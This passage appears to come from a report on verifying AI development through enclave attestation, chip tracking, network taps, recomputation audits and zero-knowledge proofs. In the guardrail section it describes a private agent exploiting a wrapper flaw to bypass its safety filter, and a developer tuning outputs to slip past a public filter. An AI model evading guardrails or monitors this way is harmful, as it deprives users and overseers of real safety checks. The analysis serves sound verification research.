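Hidden data can do only what the approved program lets it do. If the program just multiplies weights and outputs words, malicious weights can change the words, as in a password-locked model, but they can't open a network connection. This limit is much weaker if the program also runs scripts.

A flaw can remove the limit altogether. For example, a malformed file might let an attacker run commands inside the enclave after the chip has measured the program.

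### A safety filter with proof that it ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested how much attestation can prove when part of the program is secret. They studied AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. A developer may claim that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe answers and actions, checks everything its agent does. Users can't verify this when the agent runs on someone else's server, and the developer won't show them the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

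Their system works as follows:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs, outputs and use of tools.
2. The enclave loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
4. A user sends a question, x, and the agent produces an answer, r, under the guardrail's supervision. The enclave signs a report that contains the measurement and H(x, r), a hash of the question and answer.
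5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the published code, and recalculates the hash.

The researchers built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate the answers. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims against the web. They then simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 attempts), a byte of the signed report (100 attempts), or the answer (100 attempts). The user's checks caught every attempt.

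| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard safety check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Answering the safety test's questions | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Answering the factual test's questions | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |

The paper gives an average delay of 34%, which matches the first two rows, but the average of all four is about 30%. Producing the signed report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server at $0.0104, mainly because the enclave must keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which many businesses could afford.

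The delays and costs are acceptable, but proving that the guardrail ran doesn't prove that the agent is safe. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so the system could attach a valid proof to much of the rest. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer could also practice evading it on their own copy. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that tricks the guardrail and then presents a genuine proof alongside misleading advice.

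The private agent could also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not executable code. This would make it harder for the agent to take over the enclave, but the developer could still instruct the agent to phrase bad advice so that the filter accepts it.

One version of the system also left the question out of the hash. A report from that version shows that the guardrail approved the words "Yes, that's safe", but does not show what the user had asked. The institute's test avoids this gap because its signed result includes both commitments and the hash of the settings file.

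### Beside it on the same machine

A server has many processors besides the ones that sign reports. Its network card, its storage drives and the controller that lets administrators manage it remotely all run their own firmware, which an enclave's report doesn't normally cover. If the enclave's encryption works, a malicious network card can't read the weights or change the score undetected, but it can still record the size and timing of messages, or block them.

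Large clusters have more places to hide tools. Suppose the Verifier requires every AI chip to keep a signed log of its work. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could mix in altered chips that keep no log and exchange data with one another, or use an altered CPU to send unlogged instructions to an unaltered GPU. To prevent this, each chip could connect only to chips with a certificate signed by the Verifier. The main CPU could also list every chip in the cluster in its signed log. Encrypted connections, repeated challenges or cameras could help show that nobody swapped a chip afterward.

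Firmware poses a problem similar to the one posed by Thompson's compiler. Firmware helps to measure itself, so malicious firmware might report the hash of a clean version. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need to take some chips apart and scan the memory that stores the firmware.

The developer could also restart the machine between tests, run a prohibited job, and never request a report, since the machine normally produces one only when someone asks. The paper proposes that each chip keep a secure count of the records it has signed. If the count is 41 and the developer hands over only 40 records, the institute knows that one is missing. This works only if the developer can't start the chip without the counting software. Hardware companies have tried to make such software impossible to turn off, but attackers found flaws in their designs.

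### Beyond the machine

The guardrail experiment also depended on Llama Guard and GPT-5.1, which ran on other companies' servers, outside the enclave. The measured code determined which services the wrapper called, and the wrapper could check a server's certificate to confirm that it had reached the right company. But neither the measurement nor the certificate shows which model the company ran. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust these services.

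Each outside service could attest to its own code, but that code might call further services, which would also have to attest. A scoring program with no outside connections avoids this problem. Such a program would work for the institute's 500 questions, but not for an agent that has to search the web. A sealed test can also underestimate a model. For example, the developer's model might do badly alone but well with a specialist biology database, which the enclave would not contain.

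The developer also keeps its original weights, so it can run another copy without safeguards in a different building. Attestation can show a customer which model produced an answer, but it doesn't cover what the developer's staff run. Baker and colleagues note that checking public AI products would miss private uses such as disinformation or cyberattacks.

### Why "nothing else ran" is harder to prove

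A signed report can show that one machine ran a particular program. To show that no other program ran anywhere, the Verifier also needs a complete inventory of the machines that could have run one. Reports from known machines can't establish that the inventory is complete. Suppose the developer registers 10,000 chips and all of them produce valid reports. The Verifier would receive the same reports if the developer had another 1,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse.

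Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims:

- The Prover did the declared work in the way it described.
- That work meets the rules. For example, the model scored below the limit.
- The declared machines did no other large job.
- The Prover has no large undeclared cluster that could break the rules.

If all four are true, the Prover is complying, at least in its large-scale work. Attestation can provide evidence for the first three if the chips are secure, but very little for the fourth unless every relevant chip has a lock that prevents unapproved use.

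A cheat will usually violate the claim that is hardest to check. If the Verifier has a 95%, 90%, 80% and 30% chance of detecting violations of four claims, the cheat will violate the last one, and the Verifier will have only a 30% chance of catching it. Raising the 95% to 99% with better attestation would not help. A cheat could also combine small violations, such as some unreported work in a declared data center and some in a hidden one. The Verifier can allow for this by setting a lower limit on each kind of violation than on the total.

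The wording of a rule affects how much of this the Verifier needs. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a company to do something is easier to check than a rule against doing it. One good report can show that a developer ran the institute's required test, but the institute needs the inventory to check that the developer has no dangerous model anywhere.

### Counting the chips

An inventory could list data centers or the chips inside them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends focusing on chips. At the time, fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips, while the world had tens of thousands of data centers, most of which had none of these chips. A state can also spread one training run across several sites, so each site may look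 too small to matter.

Inspectors could register each chip, with its owner and location, as it leaves the factory. Owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would visit to count the chips, install cameras and confirm that old chips had been destroyed. They could also visit data centers during construction to look for hidden rooms, as inspectors do at nuclear sites.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of 100,000 registered chips have disappeared, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a sample from the registry can't include a chip that nobody registered. Chips already in use are therefore the hardest to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data center GPUs in 2023 alone. Sales records, declarations and intelligence could help locate many of these, but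 probably not all.

### Locating chips by timed replies

Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel in both directions. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

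This method locates the key rather than the chip, so a laptop with a copied key could answer from the declared building while the chip works somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 has a private key that could be used for these replies, but Scher and Thiergart were unsure how well the chip protects it. They thought chips with better security would take at least two years to develop. Even a perfect reply shows only where a chip is, so the Verifier still needs other evidence of what it is doing.

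### Limiting what crosses the boundary

The two sides could also restrict the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. Training a model across several sites usually requires sending large weight updates between them, while answering questions requires sending only short pieces of text.

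Suppose the weights and each full update take up 100 gigabytes, and the outside connection carries one megabyte a second. One update would take about 28 hours to send, so training with frequent exchanges would be impractical. At four bytes per token, the same connection could carry 250,000 tokens of text every second, enough for many users. Newer training methods exchange updates less often, which weakens the limit but doesn't remove it.

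The same connection would let somebody copy the weights out in 28 hours. Limiting it to one kilobyte a second would extend this to more than three years, but the connection could then carry only 250 tokens a second. A limit that prevents training across several sites may therefore be far too loose to stop theft, and the two sides would also have to check outgoing data.

Keeping the weights inside matters because a copy can run anywhere with enough chips. Scher and Thiergart think that confining a model to a few closely monitored data centers may be the only chance to monitor all its uses. They cite a RAND analysis suggesting that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. Baker and colleagues mention another possible method, encrypting every copy so that only chips with the agreed controls can decrypt it.

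### Measuring power

Electricity use can reveal a very large data center but may not a modest one. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so an existing building could hide a cluster of this size.

Power meters are more useful inside a declared data center, where they can show how long the chips were working. The Verifier can then compare the total with the time that the declared jobs should have taken:

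chip-hours needed = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it can range from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose the Verifier assumes 40% but the developer can reach 50%. The declared job will take only four-fifths of the chip-hours the Verifier expects, leaving a fifth for secret work. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to hiding 2,000 chips.

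The Verifier could instead assume very high utilization, but an honest developer with less efficient software could not then account for all of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers improve their software, and comparing detailed patterns of power use with the patterns that declared jobs should produce. Some error would remain, so this method works best when a small amount of unexplained computing is tolerable.

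### People who know

Large AI projects need many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A hidden cluster would also involve builders, electricians, suppliers and security staff. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A state could lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely.

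Ordinary encrypted messaging may not protect a whistleblower whose government controls the computer or has a camera in the room. The paper therefore proposes that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the Verifier. All visits would be the same length, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could read the parts of the employer's declaration about their own work and say whether those parts were true. The two sides would agree in advance what employees could disclose, and the Verifier could offer rewards or asylum.

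Interviews might also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, since a large group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the Prover's cooperation by recruiting agents, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

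None of these methods has a known success rate, and they may become less effective as AI systems do more of the research. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few, although people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centers.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. In a full implementation, each layer would address all four claims in some way, so that if one layer failed, the others could compensate.

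| Layer | Evidence about declared machines | Protection against undeclared machines |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of every job | Chips won't run without approval |
| Devices on network connections | Data passing between chips match the declared jobs | Sealed servers won't run without approval |
| Power meters and other sensors | The chips' working time adds up | Inspectors trace chips from factory to destruction |
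| Whistleblowers | Employees report false declarations | Employees and suppliers report hidden sites |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts conflict with the declarations | Employees' accounts reveal hidden sites |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence of prohibited work | Agencies find hidden sites |

The second and third layers also need separate computers to analyze the evidence. The paper treats satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspicious buildings as supplements because a determined state could probably get around them.

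The layers look less independent for undeclared machines. A lock on a chip or server works only if somebody has installed it. Factories could install locks on new chips, but inspectors would have to find older chips before locking them. An old chip that tracing misses will probably lack a lock too. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could then be the only protection.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in the full system. But they expect that it will be possible to circumvent the layers based on chips, network devices and sensors until researchers solve several technical problems. States could set up the three layers based on people much sooner. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the technology isn't ready, but they are more hopeful about using physical access instead. Governments that urgently wanted an agreement could let inspectors visit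 data centers and read code, though they would lose some secrecy.

Both proposals accept that some computing will escape detection. The RAND paper covers the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. It says that the first two layers might also monitor smaller uses, but that the other four probably could not do so reliably. Scher and Thiergart think that a state with 5,000 spare chips could probably hide them. They say that searching for data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they consider tracking the chips more reliable.

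### When a hidden cluster matters

Whether such a gap is serious depends on what the hidden chips could do. Suppose that training a new leading model takes 100,000 H100s 90 days, or nine million chip-days. An existing model with 100 gigabytes of weights can run on eight H100s. The table gives the training time for undeclared clusters of different sizes. The last row is for chips split among 20 sites, with 30% added to the time, based on Scher and Thiergart's illustration of a 30% increase in cost.

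| Undeclared chips | Approximate power | Time to train the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | 3,100 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | 25 years |
| 5,000 | 6 megawatts | 5 years |
| 100,000 at 20 sites | 120 megawatts | 117 days |

If the rule limits the training of new models, missing eight chips hardly matters, and missing even 1,000 may be acceptable. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A cheater with 1,000 hidden chips would need 100 times as long as one with 100,000 chips in one place. With 5,000 hidden chips, it would need only 20 times as long, and if it could hide 20 clusters of that size, it could train the model in about four months.

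If the rule forbids using a dangerous model that already exists, eight chips are enough to break it. A small team could use them to ask the model about biological weapons, though they could not serve millions of customers. No inventory in either proposal would reliably find eight chips, so the two sides would have to keep the model's weights from leaving the approved machines.

Acceptable gaps also grow more dangerous with time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After two years, the nine million chip-days would fall to one million, and the cluster of 5,000 chips could finish in 200 days instead of five years. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They think it should be used to monitor the most advanced models,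 so that others have time to prepare defenses before the same abilities spread.

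## Verification that does not depend on attested chips

Attestation works only if both sides trust a key inside a chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that rival states should mostly stop looking for a chip they can both trust. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He would let each side use its own processors and check them against the other's. Both sides would then have to trust only parts that contain no logic, such as glass fibers that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

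Other researchers hope to do without trusted machines by using zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical evidence that the Verifier can check on its own computer.

### Recording the traffic

Cankaya starts with a group of AI chips that can communicate with the outside world only over a monitored cable. The group might contain a few hundred chips, enough to run a large model without sending its internal calculations over the cable. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep timestamped records of their traffic. In his design, recording works as follows:

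1. A customer's question enters over the cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibers together, sends a copy of the light to the Verifier's tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches of an agreed size. It can't tell a question from a software update, so its logic is simple enough to build into a circuit with no software.
3. The hashes leave the building over a fiber that both sides can watch. The Prover recalculates each hash from its own copy of the traffic, which shows that the tap has sent out nothing else.
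4. The Prover keeps the original data and lists what each range of hashes contains, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

The Verifier ends up with commitments to all the traffic but none of the data, which never leave the building even in encrypted form.

A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of its light pulses. To prevent this, the Prover's equipment converts the hashes to electrical signals and resends them as new light pulses at different times. A second splitter gives the Verifier's tap a copy of what the Prover sent, so the Prover can't alter the hashes. The tap adds no timestamps because their last digits could also carry a message.

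### Recomputing a sample

The Verifier can later choose some of the hashes at random and ask the Prover to account for them. The check takes place in a sealed room inside the Prover's data center. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers with different hardware and software. The Prover trusts one cluster, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. An audit has six steps:

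1. The Verifier sends the chosen hashes into the room over a one-way link.
2. The Prover supplies the matching data, the model's weights and the settings of the original run.
3. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the commitments.
4. Each cluster recomputes the model's answer and compares it with the recorded one.
5. Each cluster checks the record against the agreed rules. For example, it might check that the model is on an approved list and that the customer was not asking for help with a weapon.
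6. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree. If there is no problem, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the Verifier chose.

In the running example, the institute could use such audits to check that the developer's customers are getting the model that the institute tested.

Each cluster pairs a fast, untrusted GPU with a small, simple computer. The small computer sends the GPU only the inputs, then compares the GPU's output with the recorded answer. A corrupted GPU can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

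The room has a precedent in arms control. A system called CIVET used simple hardware and jointly developed software to analyze radiation measurements from nuclear warheads, and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

### When honest calculations disagree

Recomputation can give a different answer even if nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

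The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the GPU's model and software, how the AI model is divided among chips, and how many questions the GPU processes at once. A different order can change the sum slightly, which can change one word of an answer, and every later word may then differ.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the Prover avoid calculations whose order depends on chance and record the settings that determine how the rest run. Only the number of questions processed together changes during ordinary use, so keeping this record adds little overhead. Cankaya's emulator then repeats the GPU's additions and rounding in the same order on other hardware. Some GPU instructions round differently from the usual standard, so the emulator looks up their results in stored tables, one of which takes up 4 gigabytes. Cankaya has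 demonstrated the method on a model with four billion weights but has not optimized it for speed.

The two sides could instead tolerate small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors in recomputed results were small but grew with the length of the calculation. Tolerance is easier to implement, but a cheat could hide messages in whatever differences the Verifier accepts.

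### False alarms

Some mismatches will remain even with an exact emulator, because a cosmic ray or a failing chip can change a bit. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a training run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 errors.

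Cankaya treats three outcomes differently. If the Prover can't supply data that match a commitment, it has failed the audit. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the Prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may have failed, so the two sides investigate. If the clusters disagree with one another, the room releases nothing and an investigation follows.

An agreement would soon collapse if it punished every fault, but a Prover could hide cheating among honest faults if they were all excused. Suppose one honest record in 100,000 fails to reproduce, and the Verifier checks 3,000 records a day. The Verifier would get about 11 false alarms a year. If the Prover also falsified one record in 100,000, the Verifier could expect about 22 alarms a year, and it might take most of a year to be confident that something was wrong. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000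 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so it could falsify 170,000 of them daily at the same rate of one in 100,000.

He recommends testing extensively beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He does not specify the series, which he considers partly a political question.

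The Verifier's cluster could also send information out of the room by deliberately causing faults. Cankaya counts one bit per fault, but a cluster that could choose which of 3,000 checks to spoil would send almost 12 bits with a single fault. He would set a limit on faults and investigate if the clusters exceeded it.

### How many checks are enough

If a fraction p of the records is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

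1 − (1 − p)^n

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a large data center needs no more checks than a small one. The formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the false records they examined, the Verifier would need 6,000 checks instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a false rate of 0.1%.

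Even 0.1% of 17 billion daily requests is 17 million. If a small team sent 1,000 requests a day to a banned model, 3,000 random checks a day would have only about a 6% chance of selecting any of them in a year. As with samples of chips, random checks are much better at detecting widespread violations than rare ones.

### What the taps miss

None of this covers traffic that never passes a tap. An undeclared data center has no taps, so the Verifier still needs an inventory of machines. In a declared data center, the Prover might bypass the taps by sending data by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and jamming could keep such channels below about a kilobit per second, but blocking them completely would be much harder. At four bytes per token, a kilobit per second is about 2.7 million tokens a day, far too little for large-scale training across sites but plenty for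 a small team's questions to a model.

The chips could also do secret work between recorded jobs and store the results. To prevent this, the Verifier can fill their memory with random data, then ask for pieces from random positions. Quick, correct replies show that the memory has little room for anything else, provided the chips can't fetch the data from another machine. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

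Training is harder to record than ordinary use because the chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data. The Verifier would need either much faster taps or a monitored boundary around the whole training cluster. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes committing to every training step and challenging some of them later, using compact fingerprints of the weights and data to keep the record manageable.

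### The Glass Perimeter

The Glass Perimeter is a simplified version of Cankaya's design, named after the glass fiber that separates the two sides' electronics. It describes each hash as covering one answer, although Cankaya's tap hashes arbitrary slices of traffic. The sealed room normally contains two computers, one for each side. If the computers find an apparent violation, a neutral party's computer might judge how serious it is, or a team of people might come to investigate.

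The proposal also includes a speculative idea for making training easier to audit, which is to use methods that exchange updates less often. Between exchanges, separate groups of chips work on their own data, so the Verifier might be able to recompute one group's work instead of taking over the whole data center to repeat a stretch of training. This would work only if the group's calculations were exactly reproducible.

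### Proofs anyone can check

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In the toy key exchange, the developer's enclave had the secret power 5 and sent the number 3, the remainder of 2^5 after dividing by 29. The developer can prove that it knows the secret without disclosing it:

1. The developer picks a random number, 9, and sends the remainder of 2^9, which is 19.
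2. The institute replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The developer calculates 9 + 4 × 5 = 29, divides by 28 and sends the remainder, 1.
4. The institute calculates 2^1 = 2 and 19 × 3^4 = 1,539. Dividing 1,539 by 29 also leaves 2, so the proof is valid.

The random 9 keeps the developer's reply from revealing the secret 5. Someone who didn't know the 5 could guess the challenge in advance and prepare a reply to it, but real systems use numbers so large that the guess would almost never be right. The institute doesn't have to trust the developer's computer, because a false reply would fail the institute's own calculation.

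For an AI model, the statement might be that the developer knows weights that match the March commitment and produce a given answer to a given question. Software converts the model's calculations into a very large set of equations, and the proof shows that they all hold. Cankaya notes that the standard systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, because it determines the form of the equations.

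An ordinary proof of this kind has a serious drawback in the running example, because the developer must see the institute's questions to carry out the calculation it is proving. The proof protects only the developer's secrets, whereas a secure enclave would also protect the institute's.

Generating zero-knowledge proofs is also slow. ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a single answer from a model with 81 million weights. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving 500 answers would take 4.6 days on one GPU, or a little over an hour on 100. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that VeriLoRA, which proves a low-compute form of additional training, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

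These speeds are more tolerable if only a sample of answers has to be proved. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of his example company's fleet, could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about 1,000 GPUs to give the same confidence, assuming that the GPU time per proof continues to rise with the square root of the model's size.

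These proofs cover a close approximation of the GPU's calculation, not the exact one, because they use whole numbers, which have no rounding errors. Running Cankaya's emulator inside a proof would solve this, but nobody yet knows how much more computation it would take.

### The claim about frontier training

Proving an entire training run is much harder than proving an answer. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times, which would make it hopelessly impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the developer's overhead could be a single-digit percentage. Their design combines four measures:

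- Before training, the developer commits to its procedure, its data and the starting weights.
- During training, it hashes six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step.
- A network tap, or a network card with attested firmware, hashes the messages between servers.
- An auditor later chooses steps and results at random. The developer repeats those calculations and proves that sampled numbers match the commitments.

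The proof checks the GPU's actual rounded arithmetic without revealing the architecture. It could also include a running count of operations to show that a run stayed below an agreed limit.

Most of the saving comes from proving only a small part of the training run. For the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, proving one step is estimated to take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. The suggested mix of checks would cost about $326,000 in total, because it includes only ten complete steps along with thousands of much smaller checks.

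Checking 4,605 numbers from a set of results would almost certainly reveal tampering if the developer had altered 1% of the set. If the developer had altered only 0.01%, the chance of detecting it would be about 37%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on the other commitments and the network records to catch some smaller changes, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof of how well this works.

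The other main source of overhead is making training exactly repeatable. The researchers measured this on a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%, for a total of about 2% to 10%. The total might be higher for longer texts. Each layer of a large model is also often divided among several GPUs, and the existing ways of making communication between those GPUs repeatable lose at least 64% of the bandwidth. The researchers propose a faster method but have not built it.

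The paper proposes a design that has not yet been built. The design covers only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, although all three are increasingly common among leading models. As of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the calculations that update a complete language model's weights in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The researchers call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say they would have to redesign the method if it could not be solved. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips.

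These methods still need a trusted tap or network card to monitor the run from outside. Without one, the developer could commit to a consistent set of numbers from a run that never took place. Neither device can detect messages between GPUs inside one server.

### How the methods compare

| | Attested enclave | Recorded traffic and recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two sides have to trust | The chip, its manufacturer and the site | Splitters, shielding and guards, plus each side's own computers | The mathematics and each side's own computers |
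| Secrecy of the weights | Depends on the chip | Depends on the sealed room | Protected by the proof |
| Secrecy of the questions | Depends on the chip | Depends on the sealed room | Not protected in an ordinary proof |
| Cost | Usually a modest slowdown on GPUs | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware's cost | Very high for each proof, but lower with sampling |
| Readiness | On sale and tested in pilots | Prototypes of some parts | Demonstrated up to 13 billion weights |
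| Tests it can run | Any program that fits | Any program, including one written after the recording | Calculations that researchers have converted into equations |

Recomputation is the more flexible alternative to attestation, because the Verifier can reexamine old records with better software. A Prover that cheats would have to anticipate every test that anyone might invent before it is allowed to delete the data. The sealed room could also run the institute's 500 questions. But every cluster receives all the inputs, so a machine the developer trusts would receive the questions inside the developer's building. The institute would have to be confident that only the verdict could leave the room.

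The developer would also worry about the room, because it would contain programmable computers from the Verifier alongside the developer's weights. Cankaya says that a leak of even a few bits could matter there, so the room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data center. The room might need only three server racks, which makes this protection more feasible. The two sides could put the room in a neutral data center, but the developer's records would then have to leave its own building.

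Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the room, and Cankaya would switch to them if they became good enough. The taps would stay because, although a proof can show that the developer calculated an answer correctly, the Verifier also needs independent evidence that the data center sent that answer.

### Prototypes and the 2026 AViD workshop

On May 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, brought together over 100 researchers and engineers for a workshop on verifying AI development. The summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes progress with every approach but says that many are not ready for use at scale. Current confidential computing is generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The summary also says that evidence from trusted hardware alone is probably not enough against a powerful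 state that controls the data center.

Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a recomputation prototype that overcomes variation in answers between runs. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described rapid improvements in zero-knowledge proofs. The summary offers only a forecast for real-time proofs of leading models' answers, calling them "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". Other researchers showed early work on using power measurements to distinguish types of computing without revealing secrets.

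The most immediate application was provable inference. Like attested inference, it would show which model produced an answer. According to the workshop summary, it is technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because a company could detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would link its models' outputs to a specific set of weights.

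Fewer people are working on complete systems for rival states. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an earlier workshop in Berkeley, where about 40 participants mostly agreed on a design with devices outside the AI chips and a separate verification cluster whose output both sides limit. They wanted small demonstrations made from ordinary components, and debated whether to use programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom circuits, which are more secure. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building verification tools but needs governments and AI companies to decide which claims matter most. The Berkeley participants found essentially no community in China working on verification for treaties, so China has had little part in designing a system in which it would have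 to trust half of the equipment.
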